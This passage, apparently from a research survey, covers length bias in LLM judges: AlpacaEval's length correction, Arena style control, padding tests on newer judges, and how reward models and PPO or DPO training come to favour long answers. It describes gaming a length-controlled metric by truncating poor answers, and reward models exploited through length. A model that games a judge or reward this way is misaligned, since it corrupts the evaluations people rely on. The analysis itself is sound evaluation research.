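For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap between the concise and verbose versions fell from 41 points to 10, and for Mixtral it almost disappeared. For Claude 2.1 it fell only from 15 points to 12, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure the variation relative to each model's average score, which the correction raised for most of these models, and report that it fell from about a quarter to a tenth. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a very brief answer can omit something the reader needs.

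The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preferences, many of which wrote long answers. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for length.

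Dubois and colleagues then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The Arena is also an imperfect standard, as they acknowledge, because its visitors may respond to superficial features. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises other doubts about its rankings, citing undisclosed private testing, selective reporting of scores and unequal access to data. A higher correlation therefore means better agreement with one set of human votes, some of which may themselves reward length.

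Correcting for length creates new ways to cheat. A developer could cut a model's poor answers to a few characters and keep only the good ones at full length. The regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a much higher win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. This reduced the controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

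They also tried two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages a model's results on answers longer than the baseline's with its results on shorter ones, giving each group equal weight. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Measure | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by cutting bad answers |
|---|---|---|
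| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The balanced win rate is easy to manipulate because a few good answers in one group can count as much as hundreds of bad ones in the other. The normalised win rate is harder to manipulate this way than the length-controlled one, but it matches the Arena slightly less well.

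### Objections to the correction

The correction can remove credit for length that serves the reader. If a model writes longer answers because it explains more, and the judge rewards the explanation, the regression may attribute that reward to length. Hu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's questions with three different prompts. People and a GPT-4 judge then compared these answers with GPT-4's standard ones.

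They also tested another remedy, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length band. The five bands run from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The last two columns show these comparisons.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
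| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The raw win rates are within about 5 points of people's preferences, while the length-controlled rates are off by 7 to 24 points. People preferred the answers from the last prompt two thirds of the time, but the length-controlled win rate for those answers is slightly below 50%. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable because length strongly affects what people prefer.

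These figures don't by themselves refute the method, because the controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if the answers were equally long, and the people in the first column compared answers of different lengths. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption. The raw win rate is the right one for predicting which answers users will choose, but finding out whether a model wins for reasons other than length requires a controlled one.

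The matched comparisons are a fairer test of the regression because the answers being compared have similar lengths. For the detailed answers, the regression's estimate of 54.1% is close to the judge's 55.4%. For the other two prompts, it is off by 7 and 8 points. This is still an imperfect test, since AdapAlpaca changes the length of the reference, while the regression assumes a change in the length of the model's answer. Hu and colleagues also point out that writing a reference to a set length may change its quality.

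The regression also assumes that the effect of length always has the same shape. Its tanh curve rises and then levels off, so it can't describe a judge that favours moderately longer answers but marks down very long ones. Saito and colleagues found in their creative writing test that the relationship between length and GPT-4's verdicts differed between the three prompts, and they warn that correcting for length afterwards is hard without knowing the shape for each prompt. But a leaderboard needs only an average over hundreds of instructions, so errors on individual prompts may partly cancel. Researchers could also replace the tanh with a curve that rises and then falls. Dubois and colleagues show that the corrected score remains a proper win rate as long as swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the length term.

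Finally, AlpacaEval's length coefficients describe how one judge, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, responded to each chatbot's answers, and a newer judge would need its own. Dubois and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. All three judges ranked the same five models in the same order, but the June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 20.5% of its comparisons when Claude 3 Opus judged and 34.3% when Mistral Large did. The comparison gives win rates but no length coefficients, so it doesn't show which judge had the strongest preference for length.

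Researchers comparing length coefficients between judges would need to report how large each coefficient is relative to the effect of quality because, as with position bias, a judge can improve without losing its preference for length. Suppose the longer of two answers is worse, giving a model term of −0.2, and the length term is 0.6. The longer answer wins with a probability of σ(0.4), or 60%. A judge four times as sensitive to the quality gap has a model term of −0.8. With the same length term, the longer answer now wins with a probability of σ(−0.2), or 45%.

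### Style control on human votes

A similar correction can be applied to human judges. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, asked in *Does style matter?* why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high in the Arena and Claude so low. The ranking changed when LMSYS adjusted it for answer length and markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

The Arena rates models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of winning depends on the difference between two ratings. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

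$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k c_k z_k\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' ratings, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers on style feature $k$, and $c_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression estimates the ratings and style effects together, so a model gets less credit for votes that its style can explain. AlpacaEval's regression has a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas this one has a single coefficient for each style feature, shared by all models. After putting the features on a comparable scale, Arena found that length was the dominant style factor and markdown was secondary.

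This doesn't show that voters are biased towards length. Longer answers may contain more of what voters want, and the regression can't separate that benefit from the effect of length itself. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emoji and emotional tone to the list of features and has the same problem. Arena describes that analysis as observational and warns that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

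Other leaderboards have adopted the idea, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which ranks models by users' votes and adjusts for answer length, markdown and loading time. The Arena, now called LMArena, has published its ranking code and has kept a public log of changes to its method since September 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Users of the code need to check which version of the ranking it produces, because the basic example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses only the names of the two models and the winner, so its ratings still include any effect of length on votes.

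Human votes could also provide a baseline for judges. Fitting the same regression to people's votes and several judges' verdicts on the same answers would show which judges respond to length more strongly than people do, and whether that difference has shrunk in newer models. Because some of the benefit of useful length would affect both length coefficients, comparing them would be fairer than looking at a judge's coefficient alone. The comparison still wouldn't show how much of the preference judges share with people is justified.

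## Length preference in released judges from 2023 to 2026

### A list written out twice

In 2023, a simple test exposed some judges' preference for length. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. An answer with five interview tips, for example, became one with ten, the last five repeating the first five in other words. Each judge compared the lengthened answer with the original and failed if it preferred the lengthened one.

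Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). The judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the failures weren't random choices between equal texts.

One answer in the test contains the other, so the two differ little in substance and even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. GPT-4's good result also calls for some caution. It rests on only 23 answers, so the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 28%, and a list that repeats itself is an easy kind of padding to spot. Saito and colleagues found in the same year that GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer of two creative texts. The scoring also penalizes only a preference for longer answers, so a judge that always chose the shorter one would get a perfect result.

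### Padding the worse answer and padding the better one

Lukassen and colleagues tested for both kinds of error with CALM's 500 pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions. CALM includes padded versions of only the worse answers, so they had GPT-4-Turbo pad the better ones using the same instructions. One question asks how much a pen costs if it is \$1 cheaper than a magazine that costs half as much as a \$4 book. The better answer is 41 words long and its padded version is 79, with additions such as "interestingly enough" and a last sentence stating that the result can be "firmly concluded".

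The table shows how many points the padded answer's share of wins rose or fell. The second column gives the worse answer's approximate share of wins before padding, taken from each judge's accuracy on the original pairs.

| Judge | Worse answer's wins before padding | Change when the worse answer is padded | Change when the better answer is padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | +13 | +9 |
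| GPT-4o | 1% | +2 | −4 |
| Five judges of 2026 | 2% to 6% | −1 to −4 | −10 to −19 |

Padding made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer, whether it was the better or the worse one. It chose the worse answer about twice as often when that answer was padded. The five judges from 2026 were less likely to choose an answer when it was padded, most clearly when it was the better one.

With GPT-4o as the judge, padding slightly helped the worse answer and slightly hurt the better one, which could happen if the extra text made the pairs a little harder to judge. That explanation doesn't work for the newer judges, because the worse answer lost some wins when it was padded. If padding had only made these judges less certain, the worse answer should have gained some.

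The newer judges' changes look much smaller in the third column than in the fourth, but the judges may react equally strongly to padding in both. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 97% of pairs, but in only 82% after that answer is padded, a drop of 15 points. Padding has cut the answer's odds from 97:3 to 82:18, a factor of about seven. If padding the worse answer cuts its odds by the same factor, the judge goes from picking it in 3% of pairs to 0.4%, a drop of less than 3 points.

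If a test padded only the worse answer, the penalty for padding would make the 2026 judges look slightly more accurate, because they would choose the better answer more often. Lukassen and colleagues found a clearer case of this when they added invented citations to answers. The median typed decision model penalized the citations, so its accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when they were on the worse answer and fell to 41% when they were on the better one. They therefore recommend adding each irrelevant feature to the answer where it could lower accuracy, or to both answers in turn.

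By their criterion, all five general-purpose judges from 2026 are biased when the better answer is padded, but only three of the eight typed decision models are. The 2026 judges did better than all eight of these models on answer order, however.

### Whether marking down padding is a mistake

Calling this reaction a bias assumes that the padded answer is still the better one. It probably is, since the padding only repeats what the answer already says and the competing answer is deliberately less clear and coherent. The judge's prompt also includes an instruction to ignore length, so a judge that switches to the other answer after padding seems not to have followed it.

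Under the prompt, the judge must not judge by length but must weigh helpfulness and relevance, and filler reduces both. A judge could therefore follow the prompt and still mark the padded answer down for its redundancy.

The way CALM produced the pairs strengthens this objection. Its instructions told GPT-4-Turbo what a better answer needs, and they mention concise language under clarity. Padding therefore removes part of what made the better answer better. The two answers also started at about the same length, so the padded one is now wordier, and its label as the better answer depends on whatever advantage it still has in coherence and tone.

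The redundant answer's remaining advantage varies from pair to pair. In the pen example, the competing answer is 53 words of slang that tell the reader to slash the price in half and end with "the pen's a dollar, dude". Some readers would prefer it to 79 words of filler. In another pair about the hundredth term of a sequence, the worse answer compares the sequence to hopscotch and counts hops at length before reaching 402. The clear answer should still win that pair despite some redundancy.

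GPT-4o shifted only 4 points away from the same padded answers. The verdicts alone don't show which judges are more accurate. GPT-4o may be too lenient toward a real flaw, or the newer judges may have acquired a length penalty and be marking down answers that are still better despite the padding.

Lukassen and colleagues didn't collect human verdicts on the padded pairs, which would help in interpreting the newer judges' choices. If people also turned away from the padded answer in 10% to 19% of pairs, and largely in the same ones, the judges would be tracking quality as people see it, whereas they would be overreacting if people mostly stayed with it. The researchers warn that GPT-4-Turbo's rewrites may change more than the intended property, and for their test of emotional tone they say that only human judgments could separate a biased reaction from a justified one.

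Researchers could also keep the length fixed and vary the content. For the pen question, they could write two 80-word answers, one that repeats itself and one that uses the extra words to check the arithmetic. If a judge marked down only the repetitive answer, it would be penalizing redundancy. If it marked down both equally against the 41-word answer, length would be the more likely cause.

The results show that newer judges penalise redundant text, but until someone runs these tests, they don't show that the judges penalise length beyond what quality warrants. A judge that penalises filler helps developers choose between two equally clear replies, but it is less useful when the clearer or more complete reply is also the wordier one.

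### Answers expanded with detail

Soumik found no such uniform reaction among five judges from 2024 and 2025. The study appeared in April 2026, but the tests ran between April and June 2025, so these judges are a generation older than the ones that marked down padding. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that added no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178.

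The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. If there are no ties, a score of +0.44 means the longer answer won 36 of the 50 comparisons. The last column comes from a separate check, described below.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis, five criteria and both orders | Preferred the complete answer (plain prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
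| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Soumik reads the plain-prompt results as a split between judges that prefer longer answers and judges that are more sensitive to quality, with Claude Sonnet 4 preferring concise answers. With 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error is up to about 0.28 either way, so the preferences of Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro for longer answers are clear. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 (a difference of six verdicts) and GPT-4o's −0.04 (two verdicts) are too small to show a preference for shorter answers.

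In 16 of the 50 pairs, the text meant to be the expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. An earlier analysis had scored verdicts by position in the prompt, and the paper's list of main claims still includes the claim that every judge prefers concise answers, which contradicts the corrected results. Position could still affect the scores, because the longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16. A judge that always picked the first answer would score (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36. None of the five judges noticeably favored either position when the answers were identical, so position probably explains little of the high scores.

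The prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4o went from no length preference to a clear preference for longer answers when Soumik asked it to analyse the answers step by step, and Claude Sonnet 4's score also rose. The prompt in the fourth column asks for scores on criteria that include completeness and depth of reasoning, and elaboration can look like both. These results make step-by-step analysis harder to recommend as a remedy. Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate with it on LLMBar and MT-Bench, but on these pairs it shifted towards longer answers that supposedly added nothing.

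The truncation check was meant to show whether a judge recognises length that serves the reader. Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs. This rules out a simple preference for shorter answers in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It is much weaker evidence about the other three, since a judge that favoured length regardless of quality would also choose the complete answer. The complete answer always came first, so any judge biased toward the first position would also have favoured it.

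GPT-4o is the only judge that both Soumik and Lukassen and colleagues tested, and both found it close to neutral with an ordinary prompt. Comparing their other results can't establish a trend. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer answers in Soumik's test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash marked padding down a year later. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was comparing plain answers with elaborated ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was judging deliberately redundant text. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash's prompt told it to ignore length.

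### Judges that look at images

Judges that assess answers about images still seem to prefer longer answers. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 of these multimodal judges, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In an additional analysis, they gave five representative judges a choice between an answer and a wordier version with the same meaning. The extra words swayed the judges more than swapping the order of the answers did, and some judges strongly favoured the wordier version. Judges that resisted one bias also tended to resist the other.

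The benchmark's nine main tests don't cover the length of answers. The closest one adds a detailed description of the image to the question, which gives the judge redundant text to read without changing the answer. Each judge scores the same answer from 1 to 10 with and without the description, and Lee and colleagues measure how stable the score is:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)},$$

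where $y$ is the original score and $\hat y$ the score after the change, averaged over all answers. The mean across judges is 0.856. For an answer that first received 8 points, a change of a single point gives 1 − 1/7 = 0.857, so redundant text in the question has a modest effect. The formula treats rises and falls alike, which means it can't reveal whether the description made judges more generous.

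It is uncertain why wordier answers do better when an image is involved, but part of the reason may be that many of these judges rely heavily on the text. When Lee and colleagues replaced the image with a black rectangle, so that the judge could no longer check the answer, scores fell on average only 29% of the way to the lowest possible score. A judge that doesn't check an answer against the image has little besides the writing to go on, and may take a fuller description for a more accurate one. Lee and colleagues didn't test this connection. Their models are also older than the text judges that penalised padding, so the images may not explain the difference.

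### A correlation near zero for all 21 judges

Norman and colleagues measured length preference using answers that differed in length naturally, without padding. For each of 21 judges, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdicts on MT-Bench pairs and the difference in length between the two answers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 of the 21 judges were below 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is much less of a practical concern than it was in 2023.

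These values are extremely small. Suppose differences in length follow a normal distribution and a judge picks the longer answer with probability $p$, however large the difference. The correlation is then about

$$r \approx 0.8\,(2p-1).$$

A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.16. A judge with a correlation of 0.01 would pick it 50.6% of the time.

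Like the share of longer answers that a judge picks, the correlation doesn't separate bias from quality. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, even a correlation of zero would suggest that the judge penalizes length. Norman and colleagues say their measure follows Dubois and colleagues, but the regression in that earlier work also accounts for the model and the instruction, unlike the simple correlation.

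The true values are probably not this close to zero. The judges agreed with the human experts on 79% to 85% of the comparisons in which the experts had a preference. If a judge matches the experts on a share $a$ of pairs and its mistakes are unrelated to length, its correlation with length is about $2a-1$ times theirs. For $a = 0.85$, the factor is 0.7. If the experts' votes had a correlation of 0.15 with length, roughly what choosing the longer answer 60% of the time would produce, the judge's correlation would be about 0.10, ten times the highest reported value.

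All 21 judges could have correlations below 0.011 only if the experts' votes were also almost unrelated to length, or if every judge happened to penalize length enough to cancel the relationship. The experts' votes may be almost unrelated to length, since a weak model can produce long, rambling answers that lose. Calculating the same correlation for those votes would test this. In other data, including HH-RLHF and the comparisons in Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, people have tended to choose the longer answer.

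The correlations look even stranger given the expected sampling error. With MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{2391} = 0.02$. A judge whose verdicts were unrelated to length would have only about a one in five chance of a correlation within 0.005 of zero, but 17 of the 21 judges had one. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so their errors aren't independent and the cluster is less improbable than it would be for 21 separate samples. It is still tight enough to raise the question of how the values were produced.

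Such values could come from a calculation that mishandles the two orders in which Norman and colleagues showed every pair. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y and the judge prefers X in both orders. When the answers swap places, the winning slot changes from first to second, and the first slot's length minus the second's changes from +100 to −100. Both comparisons therefore count towards a preference for length. If a calculation kept +100 for both, the two verdicts would cancel, and the correlation would be close to zero for any consistent judge, even one that always chose the longer answer.

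Only the flipped pairs would still contribute. With a flip rate $f$ and $n$ pairs, chance alone would produce a correlation with a typical size of $\sqrt{f/n}$. For a flip rate of 10%, that is about 0.0065, close to the range of the reported values. The published numbers are not enough to confirm this conjecture. Recalculating the correlations from the individual verdicts would show whether such a mismatch occurred.

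Norman and colleagues' comparison with reports from 2023 is weak evidence that verbosity bias has declined. In those reports, style and length accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance, but the new study reports correlations, which are on a different scale. A correlation of 0.5, for instance, accounts for 25% of the variance. The figures also come from different tests. Norman and colleagues' own study shows no sign of a decline, because judges released in 2024 already score as low as the newest ones. The correlation is 0.0031 for GPT-4o and 0.0018 for GPT-5.4, a difference far smaller than the sampling error.

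The correlations also don't distinguish judges that behaved very differently in Soumik's test. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred expanded answers there, but their correlations are only 0.0011 and 0.0025. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the lowest score in that test with the plain prompt, has a correlation of 0.0035. The two tests needn't agree, because elaboration written to add nothing differs from the extra length of a natural answer. But if the correlation measured a stable preference for length, Llama and Gemini should not have lower correlations than Claude.

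A judge's choices could correlate only weakly with length even if it strongly penalises padding. A judge that rewards extra information and penalises repetition, as GPT-4 did in the tests by Hu and colleagues, could choose longer and shorter answers equally often. This might describe the judges of 2026, but GPT-4o, the only judge in both studies, barely reacted to padding and its correlation is just as low.

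Norman and colleagues warn against generalising. They used one prompt and one definition of the bias, and they say their findings don't mean verbosity bias is solved. But they still recommend that people who validate judges with standard pairwise prompts stop emphasising verbosity bias. That advice seems premature given how the newer judges responded to padding on the better answer.

A test based on length alone can overlook the effect of elaborate writing on a judge. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Jev, a typed decision model and one of the eight models they tested, did not prefer the longer of two answers. Yet Jev's accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the answer it should have rejected was the more elaborately written one.

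## How preference training teaches a preference for length

Two of the three judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 rewarded padding, while five general-purpose judges from 2026 penalised it. The usual account of how training produces verbosity bias explains only the earlier result. In that account, people choose longer answers, a reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, training against that reward makes a chat model write longer answers, and the chat model then favours longer answers when it judges. Hu and colleagues believe that length bias arises in roughly this way. There is good evidence for the first three steps, though most of it dates from 2023 and 2024 and so concerns older models. There is little evidence for the fourth.

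### Longer answers in the preference data

Hu and colleagues found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. They attribute this to human labelling, but GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in one of the datasets and a reward model picked them in another, so part of the skew may come from models.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a small skew toward longer answers in three datasets. It was smallest in WebGPT, which records people's choices between answers to general questions, and where the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. In Stack, where upvotes on a technical forum decide which answer counts as better, the figure was 59.6%. The skew was largest in RLCD, which has no human labels. Its developers had a model write the better answers and then prompted it to write unhelpful ones, and the better answer was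 longer in 63.1% of pairs.

### What a reward model learns from a small skew

A reward model learns by adjusting its scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used earlier. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher.

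Suppose the reward model can see only which answer is longer, and gives that answer $w$ more points. If people prefer the longer answer in a share $p$ of pairs, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(w) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-w).$$

The slope of the loss is $\sigma(w) - p$, so training raises $w$ until $\sigma(w) = p$, which gives $w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For WebGPT's 55.7%, $w$ is 0.23. Length gets this weight because almost every pair differs in length and the difference is easy to detect. A factual error may be much stronger evidence of which answer is better, but it occurs in fewer pairs and is harder to recognise.

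A weight of 0.23 can still dominate the scores if the model learns little else. Say the score is $w$ times length plus $s$ times everything else, with both measured on a scale where the standard deviation is 1 and with no correlation between them. The correlation between score and length is then

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}.$$

With $w = 0.23$, the correlation is 0.22 if $s$ is 1, but 0.72 if $s$ is 0.22. The results from the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained, all based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, are consistent with this. The last column gives the average correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

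| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT has the weakest skew but the strongest correlation, and its reward model is the least accurate of the three.

To find out how reward models learn to prefer longer answers, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five passes over the preference data and recorded how far each preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, which suggests that the model had trouble learning from them. When the preferred answer scored much higher, it was usually the longer of the two. In the cases where the model wrongly gave the rejected answer a much higher score, that answer was nearly always longer.

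The training data therefore set the direction of the bias, and the reward model's limited capability makes it large, because the model fails to learn better features. More parameters didn't help much at the time, since a reward model built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 was only slightly more accurate.

Preference training can also teach a preference for shorter answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of which answer was less harmful, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because refusals are short and usually harmless.

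Later reward models have the problem too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference collection. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They also asked three people per pair which version was better. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and the preferred answer was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

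Bharadwaj and colleagues describe this as models magnifying subtle patterns in the data. But on these pairs the two averages have opposite signs, so the models went against people's preferences rather than exaggerating them. One possible reason is that such features come with real advantages in ordinary training data, where a longer answer may also be more complete. The rewriting separates the features from those advantages, which people detect and the reward model doesn't. The averages cover five features, so they don't show how large the gap is for length alone.

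### How optimisation enlarges the skew

During reinforcement learning, a penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the chat model close to its starting point. If $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the original probability of an answer, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Because $\beta$ is usually well below 1, dividing by it turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the lengths of the original answers follow a normal distribution, and the reward rises by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. The average length then rises by $0.23/\beta$ standard deviations. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 2.3 standard deviations, so the typical new answer is longer than about 99% of the old ones. Real training can stop well short of this optimum, but a preference that favors the longer answer in only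 56 of 100 choices can still change nearly every answer the model writes.

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and checked how much the reward rose within each band, so that a shift to longer answers couldn't explain the rise. They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. They then compared both kinds of trained model head to head with the original model.

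| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Stack's answers were already close to the maximum length, which left less room to gain reward by lengthening them. On all three datasets, the reward that ignored content did about as well as the one trained on preferences.

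The win rates may partly reflect a bias towards length in the judges, which were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, though. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training for length therefore changed the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to add content to make its answers longer.

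Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also makes answers longer. In Singhal and colleagues' tests, it raised the average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Hu and colleagues found the same in TÜLU 2, an open family of chat models. They compared its win rates against ordinary references and against references of matched length.

| TÜLU 2 model | Growth in answer length after DPO | Gain in win rate, ordinary references (points) | Gain in win rate, matched length (points) |
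|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39% | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 44% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 billion | 45% | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Most of the gain remains when the answers are matched for length, so DPO made the answers better as well as longer. The larger models were at least as prone as the smaller ones to write longer answers.

A model trained on a judge's preferences can pick up the judge's bias. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared labelling DPO pairs with GPT-4o to always preferring the larger model's answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers that were about 200 characters longer. The paper suggests GPT-4o's preference for length as the likely cause, but didn't test this separately.

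### From writing long answers to preferring them

None of this shows that the resulting chat model will prefer length as a judge. Reinforcement learning and DPO change how likely a model is to write a given answer. Judging answers is a different task, and ordinary preference training needn't include any examples of it.

Many judges favour length more than people do. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most of the twelve judges favoured the longer answer more than people did on most criteria. But these comparisons test finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the training data of the reward models, not of the three judges.

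A more direct test is to follow one model through its training, as Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) did in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two open 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both have public versions from after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after DPO, and OLMo-2 also has a final version trained on tasks with checkable answers. Each version compared 200 pairs of very short stories in both orders. The researchers recorded the probability of each verdict and estimated the effect of length while holding the predictability of the writing fixed. The table shows their estimates, converted to the number of percentage points a story gains if it is twice as long as its rival.

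| Judge | Question | After pretraining only | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Which is better? | +4.9 | +12.1 |
| OLMo-2 | Which is better? | −4.8 | −11.0 |
| Zephyr | Which is more creative? | +8.4 | +14.0 |
| OLMo-2 | Which is more creative? | +0.3 | +7.5 |

Training increased the preference for length in three of the four rows. In the fourth, OLMo-2 already penalized longer stories before training, and training more than doubled the penalty.

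The first two rows deserve more weight because of a check that Nik Khah and Bahreini ran. They asked each judge to choose between a story and the same words in random order. Every version passed when asked which text was better, but all the trained versions failed when asked which was more creative, and Zephyr after instruction tuning chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. On the question of which text was better, the two families moved in opposite directions.

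The researchers cut the stories off at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended mid-sentence. OLMo-2's growing penalty may be a reaction to unfinished stories, in which case the judge was getting better at detecting a flaw.

As with position bias, part of the change in the length effect may reflect only greater confidence in every verdict. On the creativity question, the spread of Zephyr's verdict probabilities roughly doubled during training, while its length effect grew by a factor of 1.7. Greater confidence can't explain OLMo-2's change on the same question, because its length effect started near zero. But most of that change happened during instruction tuning, before DPO. The effect was 0.3 points after pretraining, 5.4 after instruction tuning, 7.1 after DPO and 7.5 at the end.

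Zephyr's base model preferred longer stories before any preference training, so that training can't be the only source of the bias. Comparisons with base models are generally hard to interpret, though, because a base model may not be able to judge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that base models of up to 12 billion parameters couldn't do its judging task at all. In that case, the difference between a base model and its trained version reflects both the ability to judge and any preferences the training added. Nik Khah and Bahreini's check reduces this problem, and comparing the versions before and after DPO avoids it, since both had already learned to follow instructions.

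The experiment shows that a judge's response to length can change during training. But it covered only two small model families, ten story prompts and one kind of text, so it can't settle whether preference training generally makes chat models favor length as judges. That claim is still an inference from the way these models write.

### Taking length out of the reward

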